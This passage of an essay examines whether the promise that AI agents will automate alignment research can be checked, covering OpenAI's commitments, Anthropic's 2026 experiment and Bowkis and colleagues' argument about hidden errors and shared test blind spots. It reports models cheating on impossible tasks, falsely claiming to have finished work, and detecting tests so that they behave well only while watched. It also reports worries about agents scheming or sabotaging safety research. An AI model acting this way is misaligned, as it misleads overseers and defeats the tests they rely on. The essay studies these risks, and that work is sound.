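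Anthropic called the winning method "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its usual alignment training, because it needed just over 2,000 examples. Chen and colleagues made a smaller claim, that it used a hundred to a thousand times less data than published procedures for other companies' models, and wrote that the finding did not directly apply to alignment overall. The two procedures do different jobs, because Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many more problems than these ten.

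Anthropic and the researchers list other limits. Some failures are so new or rare that nobody has built a test for them. The researchers checked only a few general abilities and rejected a method only when the loss in those abilities was statistically clear, so a retrained model could have become worse in ways they did not notice. They also did not find out whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

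People did a large part of the work by choosing the failures and the tests. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes between running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and conceptual research, which asks what alignment should mean and how to measure it. The August agents did the first two. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people may miss systematic errors when agents work on questions without clear answers, and conceptual research consists largely of such questions.

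The word "reliably" in the title is a stronger claim than the summary's conclusion that automating research on "well-characterized failures" may soon be practical. According to the summary, the methods preserve the models' general abilities, but Chen and colleagues write on Anthropic's research blog that the methods "largely" do so. The blog's more cautious wording is more appropriate because the experiment checked only a few abilities.

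### What became of the requirements

The promises about automated alignment have gone through parts of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, but often only the company that made a promise has reported whether it was kept.

| Promise | Test or deadline | Position by December 2026 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of OpenAI's secured compute for aligning superintelligence | four years from July 2023 | the main team got far less and closed in May 2024 | anonymous insiders, partly supported by Leike |
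| A solution to the core problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027, with evidence that convinces the field | OpenAI does not yet know how to get there | OpenAI |
| An automated research intern | September 2026 | met | OpenAI, on its own measurements |
| An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "strong progress" | OpenAI |
| AI agents that can reduce measurable alignment failures | public tests and one withheld test for each failure | improvement on all ten | Anthropic, which has published the code |
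| Outside evaluators at OpenAI with the access of an employee | Altman's pledge of September 2026 | four organisations have signed up, with narrower access | OpenAI, the evaluators and Mowshowitz |

When the chemist's blocks failed their test, she reported the shortfall and the council set an easier milestone. OpenAI, by contrast, has not published a smaller compute figure to replace the 20 per cent, or a later date for solving alignment. The team closed, and OpenAI later announced different goals. Its announcement of the research intern does not mention the aim of convincing the machine learning and safety community, and relies instead on "our measurements".

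The evaluators could make up for some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence.

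Confidence that alignment will be solved also affects who works on it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. One departure proves little, and he may be right. But if many researchers or funders reasoned the same way, the belief that somebody will solve alignment could become counter-performative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, according to Transformer. Leike is fairly optimistic, but he also says that alignment being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved.

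Others doubt that the present methods will work. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) publishes and summarises his lectures from November 2026, in which he warned that models that learn to seek high scores increasingly cheat to get them. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. If he is right, an automated alignment researcher trained the same way could have the fault it was supposed to correct.

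Later that month OpenAI revised its position. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. In 2023 the company had presented alignment as the way to keep such systems under control. It now also wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and thinks the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models.

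This requirement is stricter than any in the 2023 announcement, but it does not yet bind anyone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

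## Whether the promise that AI will align AI can be tested and corrected

In the invented cement case, the research council learned that the chemist's binder was too weak when a press crushed her blocks at 27 megapascals. Nobody was hurt, and she could adjust the recipe and try again. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on aligning very capable AI has no comparable test. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research, so they are not hostile to the field. They think researchers who hand the work to AI agents could end up with a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

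### How an honest assessment can go wrong

They start from a plan much like Leike's. People and AI agents study the next, more capable agent and combine their findings in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the research each time.

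The plan fails if the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the work. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but then the researchers at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus instead on errors that neither the agents nor the people notice.

They expect these errors in work that has no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a far more capable one. People can judge some tasks well without a clear standard, such as recognising a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. But scientists have often misjudged research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and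 Einstein's theory of 1905.

Physicists could correct themselves because they could keep doing experiments. Alignment researchers can't safely do the decisive experiment, which is to give a possibly misaligned system the power to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how well these results predict the system's behaviour in the world. If that judgement is too optimistic, the company may find out only after deployment.

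Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents' mistakes will be harder to catch. Training an agent on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested would then know what the test was for. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of their later arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

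Current models sometimes misreport their work. According to company documents cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, so any claim of success had to be false. Nobody knows the correct answer in advance when the question is whether a future system is safe.

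The argument is largely theoretical. It gives good reasons to expect hidden errors but no estimate of how many would survive a careful review.

### Five tests with one blind spot

Even if every piece of research is sound, people can combine the results wrongly. Suppose a company runs five tests on a new model. Each test misses a serious flaw one time in ten, and none raises false alarms. Before testing, the company's researchers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has such a flaw. The model then passes all five tests.

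If the tests fail independently, a flawed model has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of passing all five. Passing them all therefore lowers the chance that this model is flawed from 20 per cent to about 1 in 400,000.

Now suppose that each test still misses one flawed model in ten, but all five miss the same ones, because those models can detect when they are being tested and behave well until the test is over. A flawed model then has a one in ten chance of passing all five. If a model does pass them all, the chance that it is flawed is about 1 in 41, the same as after a single test. A company that treated the five results as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 10,000.

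| Why the tests miss flaws | Chance that a flawed model passes all five | Chance that a model that has passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated reasons | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Half of each test's misses come from a shared blind spot | 1 in 20 | 1 in 81 |
| All misses come from a shared blind spot | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 |

In the middle case, half of each test's misses are unrelated to the other tests' misses, but the risk is still thousands of times higher than with independent tests. In the last case, adding ten more tests with the same blind spot would make no difference, but adding one that missed half of all flaws for an unrelated reason would cut the risk from 1 in 41 to 1 in 81.

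Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all conclude that a new agent isn't scheming and rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Using agents to do the research could make this worse, because copies of one model have the same training and probably share some blind spots. The links between papers' errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

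A model that passes all five tests doesn't show whether the tests share a blind spot. To find out, researchers can build flawed models on purpose, as OpenAI planned to in 2023, and run them through the tests. With 100 such models, independent tests would almost certainly catch every one, while tests with a shared blind spot would let about ten through. Catching all 100 is therefore a requirement that a set of tests could clearly fail. But meeting it wouldn't show that the tests catch the kinds of flaws researchers don't know how to build, which are the ones they would most like to know about.

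### Two ways to train a better judge

More human feedback won't solve the problem, because human approval is the thing that researchers can't rely on. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

One approach is generalisation, which means training agents on tasks that people can mark and hoping the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Suppose researchers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and it might learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have learned to predict a bad measure. The researchers also can't check whether the skill carried over unless they can judge the experiments, which is what they needed help with. A detailed theory of how training generalises would avoid this circularity, but researchers haven't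 developed one yet.

Some people in the industry expect broad training on checkable tasks to produce good judgement by itself, and point out that models have become good at writing. The paper argues that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models probably learned it from feedback on writing or on something close to it. Their success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how well they will do work that people judge badly.

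The other alternative is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people supervise work too difficult for them to judge directly. Most of these methods break the work into easier parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some parts will still require difficult judgements on which experts disagree. But the method still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

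They are more doubtful about putting the parts back together. A judge in the five-test example could rate each test perfectly and still get the overall risk wrong by a factor of 10,000, because existing methods have no satisfactory way of handling connections between the tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is somewhat more encouraged. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into it than he had hoped.

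The paper ends by proposing experiments that could settle some of this. Researchers could give non-experts AI help with questions that experts can already answer, and see how often their answers are right. They could ask agents to work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. If the second team missed most of the errors, a company would have good reason not to hand over its safety research to agents, and it would have learned this without deploying anything dangerous.

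### Why capability promises are easier to check

In 2021 forecasters expected that by the middle of 2025 AI systems would solve about half the problems in MATH, a set of questions from school mathematics competitions. A Google model did so in June 2022, and anyone with the answers could check its work. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that this kind of feedback is safe to collect, even if the resulting system is not. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no harm, and the developers can try again.

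Companies have met many of their promises about capability, some early, though they often judge for themselves whether they have succeeded, as OpenAI did with its research intern. Benchmarks can also be misleading, because models may have been trained on the questions or found a way to cheat, but other researchers can discover this and write a better test.

A company's record of accurate forecasts about AI capabilities is weak evidence for its forecasts about alignment, because failure is harder to see in alignment than in a field like mathematics. An investor therefore has little reason to trust a company's forecast that AI will solve alignment just because its forecasts about mathematics came true.

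Alignment researchers do get some feedback, however. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that much of their work looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is work of this kind. According to Transformer, many researchers in the 2010s thought they would have to align a powerful system correctly on the first try. Leike now says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, values "model organisms" for the same reason. These are models that researchers deliberately misalign so they can try a fix and see it fail without harming anyone.

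Some people have become much less worried as a result. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. He assumed no further progress on alignment in making the new estimate.

Something like the chemist's press therefore exists for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from this experience about systems whose work people can't follow. Leike himself says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", and Hubinger and Greenblatt also expect the serious difficulties to come with superhuman systems.

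*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, combines the two views. It rates most current language models as pretty well aligned. One reader objected in a comment that researchers already have evidence about the hard parts, since today's systems show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. The objection is fair, because the systems could have turned out otherwise. But the evidence comes from models that people can still mostly supervise, and a model may behave differently once they can't.

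Developers hope to bridge the gap in small steps, with each agent only slightly more capable than the one before. This makes each assessment easier, but a long series of assessments must then all be right. If each of ten assessments independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82 per cent. Small steps are therefore much safer if a later assessment can expose an earlier mistake in time to undo it.

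### Is general AI a fiction?

Some social scientists think that the wider promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, is already beyond correction. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it "deep hype". Hype about a product tends to collapse when the product disappoints, but deep hype concerns a transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, so nobody can verify it now and there need never be a point at which it fails. He observes that promoters describe AGI as close when they want investment, but distant enough that nobody can hold them to account. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to 40 billion dollars to pursue AGI, although researchers had not agreed on a definition.

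That describes much of the talk about AGI well, but some of the statements he collects can be checked. For instance, he reports Altman's January 2025 prediction that AI agents would soon join the workforce. That prediction could have failed, but OpenAI's own figures on its research agents suggest that it largely came true, at least inside the company.

Belsunces Gonçalves also overstates the doubts about feasibility. He cites researchers who believe that current methods can't produce AGI, and others who believe that they already have, but later writes that AGI is "not technically feasible" as if the first group had been proved right. As of 2026, agents can carry out some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. This makes it hard to call the whole enterprise speculative, though it doesn't prove that a machine will ever do everything a person can.

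His idea fits the strong promise of automated alignment better than it fits promises about capability. Nobody can now verify that AI will align systems far beyond human understanding. In 2023 OpenAI set itself a deadline, but the nearest thing to a test was whether the company had convinced other researchers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt researchers' judgement of such questions.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in the autumn of 2024. Barkett argues that both men disclaim the role of prophet and then act as prophets. Amodei, for example, says that he dislikes grandiose talk about AI, then suggests that it could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Both essays also present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without changing their conclusions, and make the companies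 seem indispensable without advertising them. They hardly mention other futures, such as slower development or development by other institutions. Since the two companies are rivals and had reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that their position in the industry pushes their leaders towards this kind of vision.

Two essays are not much evidence for such a general claim. Their authors wrote in the same genre for the same public, and Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may have contributed. He also acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether anyone was persuaded. His method could easily make his claim impossible to refute, because a leader who ignores the risks and one who admits them both seem to support the vision. But he usefully suggests asking whether the admission narrows what the author goes on to claim. OpenAI's statement in 2023 that it might not succeed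 fails this test, since the plan would have been the same without it. A commitment to stop when people could no longer check the research would pass.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that debates like these distract from the power of the few companies and investors that control the money, chips and data centres. They describe five "decoys": arguments about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. They do not dismiss research on these subjects, but think that it adds to the distraction, and that even critics help to build momentum for AI by arguing on these terms. They would rather see stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

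Vertesi and colleagues are right that ownership matters. It also affects testing, because a company that owns the model, the chips and the results can decide what outsiders learn. But an agent that schemes would be dangerous whoever owned it, and if a company were broken up, the new owners would still have to find out whether their models were safe. Vertesi and colleagues also write that there can be "no resolution" to debates about what AI can or cannot do. That may be true of AI in general, but researchers answer narrower questions all the time. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers found out within days whether agents could make a small model less deceptive.

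### Critics who help to sell the product

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, has accused critics of something similar, which he calls "criti-hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about Meta's "mind-control ray". Doctorow is referring to the company's exaggerated claim to investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who believes the claim and warns the public that Meta can control minds gives the company free advertising.

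Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary on the blog Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he complained that academics who publicly deplore technology's harms often choose to study fashionable new inventions instead. Few people use these inventions yet, so they can't be causing the harm.

The charge has some merit here. Someone who warns that AI will soon be too clever to control is also telling investors that it will soon be extremely clever. Adding that only the leading companies know enough to make it safe gives those companies a reason to ask for more money and lighter supervision.

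However, some warnings do not take the promoters' claims for granted. Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents' mistakes, an argument unlikely to attract support for automated research. Warnings can also slow a technology down. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises AI disaster scenarios for leaving out the people who would resist. He argues that expectations of AI can set off conflict and change the course of events. A frightening forecast could therefore be counter-performative, meaning that it helps to prevent what it describes. Finding out whether warnings have so far led to more investment or more restraint would require evidence, such as what investors and legislators said when they made their decisions.

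Vinsel's advice to start with present harms also works better for some technologies than for others. A city can wait to see whether electric scooters cause injuries and then change the rules. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, waiting for a badly misaligned system to cause harm would mean waiting until it was too late to correct the mistake. A critic can take both points seriously by saying how good the evidence for a capability is before warning about it.

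### Permission to proceed

Britain's capture-ready rule turned a forecast about carbon capture into a condition that new power stations could meet. To show that the promise of automated alignment has done something similar, one would need to find a law, a company's safety framework or an investment agreement in which future help from AI counts as a reason to go ahead now.

Leike's 2022 proposal and OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which made the promise, set out research plans, and neither made the release of a model depend on the expected results. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, by contrast, would require the safeguards to come first. Bowkis and colleagues describe a safety assessment that would be used to approve a particular model, based on research already done on it. They fear that this research will be weaker than it looks, which is a different problem from approving a system based on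 research that nobody has done yet.

Studies of how people talk about AI can't settle the matter either. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk can narrow the options that governments consider. They analysed one manifesto-like text from each of three groups: people who fear extinction, people who want faster development, and critics of AI's current harms. Such texts show what each group wants, but not whether any official relied on them. In the closest example of an expectation in a business deal, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least 100 billion dollars in profit, according to press reports cited by Belsunces Gonçalves. If the reports are right, companies can write a forecast about AI into a contract, but this forecast is about profit rather than safety.

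The claim that the promise of automated alignment has given companies permission to keep training new models is therefore an inference, though a plausible one. A manager who expects safeguards to improve along with the models will probably find it easier to approve the next training run. But she also has to consider competitors and investors, and might have approved it anyway. Records of such decisions would be better evidence, particularly if they listed future AI research among the measures that made a risk acceptable.

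The evidence for lock-in is weaker still. In a study of national AI policies cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach argued that investments create pressure for returns and promises create pressure to fulfil them. Their argument is about AI as a whole. Data centres are expensive to abandon, but their owners can use them for almost any kind of AI. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within a year of announcing it, which suggests that automated alignment was easy to abandon.

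Testing and correcting the promise could become harder later. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to devise the measures of alignment that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in one of those measures would then affect all the research based on it. If each agent has also helped to approve its successor, finding a fault in the third agent would mean reassessing the fourth and fifth. By then, companies might have few people left who could do this without the agents' help. They could preserve this ability by employing some researchers to check a sample of the work themselves.

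### What can be said for the promise

Leike and others who defend automated alignment can fairly object that theirs is not a bare promise, because it has the condition that people must be able to check the research. Others can test this condition, for example through the experiment with hidden errors, even if they can't yet test the final result. But the condition protects people only if the company has said beforehand what test result would make it stop, and if someone who doesn't profit from continuing can see that result.

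The alternatives depend on expectations too. An international pause would work only if governments agreed to it and could detect cheating. Leaving alignment to human researchers assumes they will finish before companies build something dangerous. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has said that safe AI is possible but will not happen without regulation, because companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer". To enforce that standard, a regulator would have to measure an extremely small risk, and tests with a shared blind spot would be of little use to either regulators or companies. Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, but only with a large investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.

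It would therefore be unreasonable to reject automated alignment simply because it relies on a forecast. A better test is how early each plan would reveal that its forecast was wrong, and what people could still do about it. If a pause failed because a country refused to sign, the failure would be public before anyone had relied on the pause, whereas an automated safety assessment could fail without anybody noticing.

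Making the promise can also bring money and people to safety work. OpenAI used its 2023 announcement to recruit from outside the field. Its team apparently got much less computing power than promised, but safety research might have received even less if nobody had made the case for it. However, donors may stop funding safety work, and researchers may stop doing it, if they conclude that AI will solve the problem.

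Funders could reduce that risk by paying for the checking before they pay for more agents. The experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose can be run with existing models and people who have time to review their work. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the funders will have learned that people can't yet rely on the agents' safety research.
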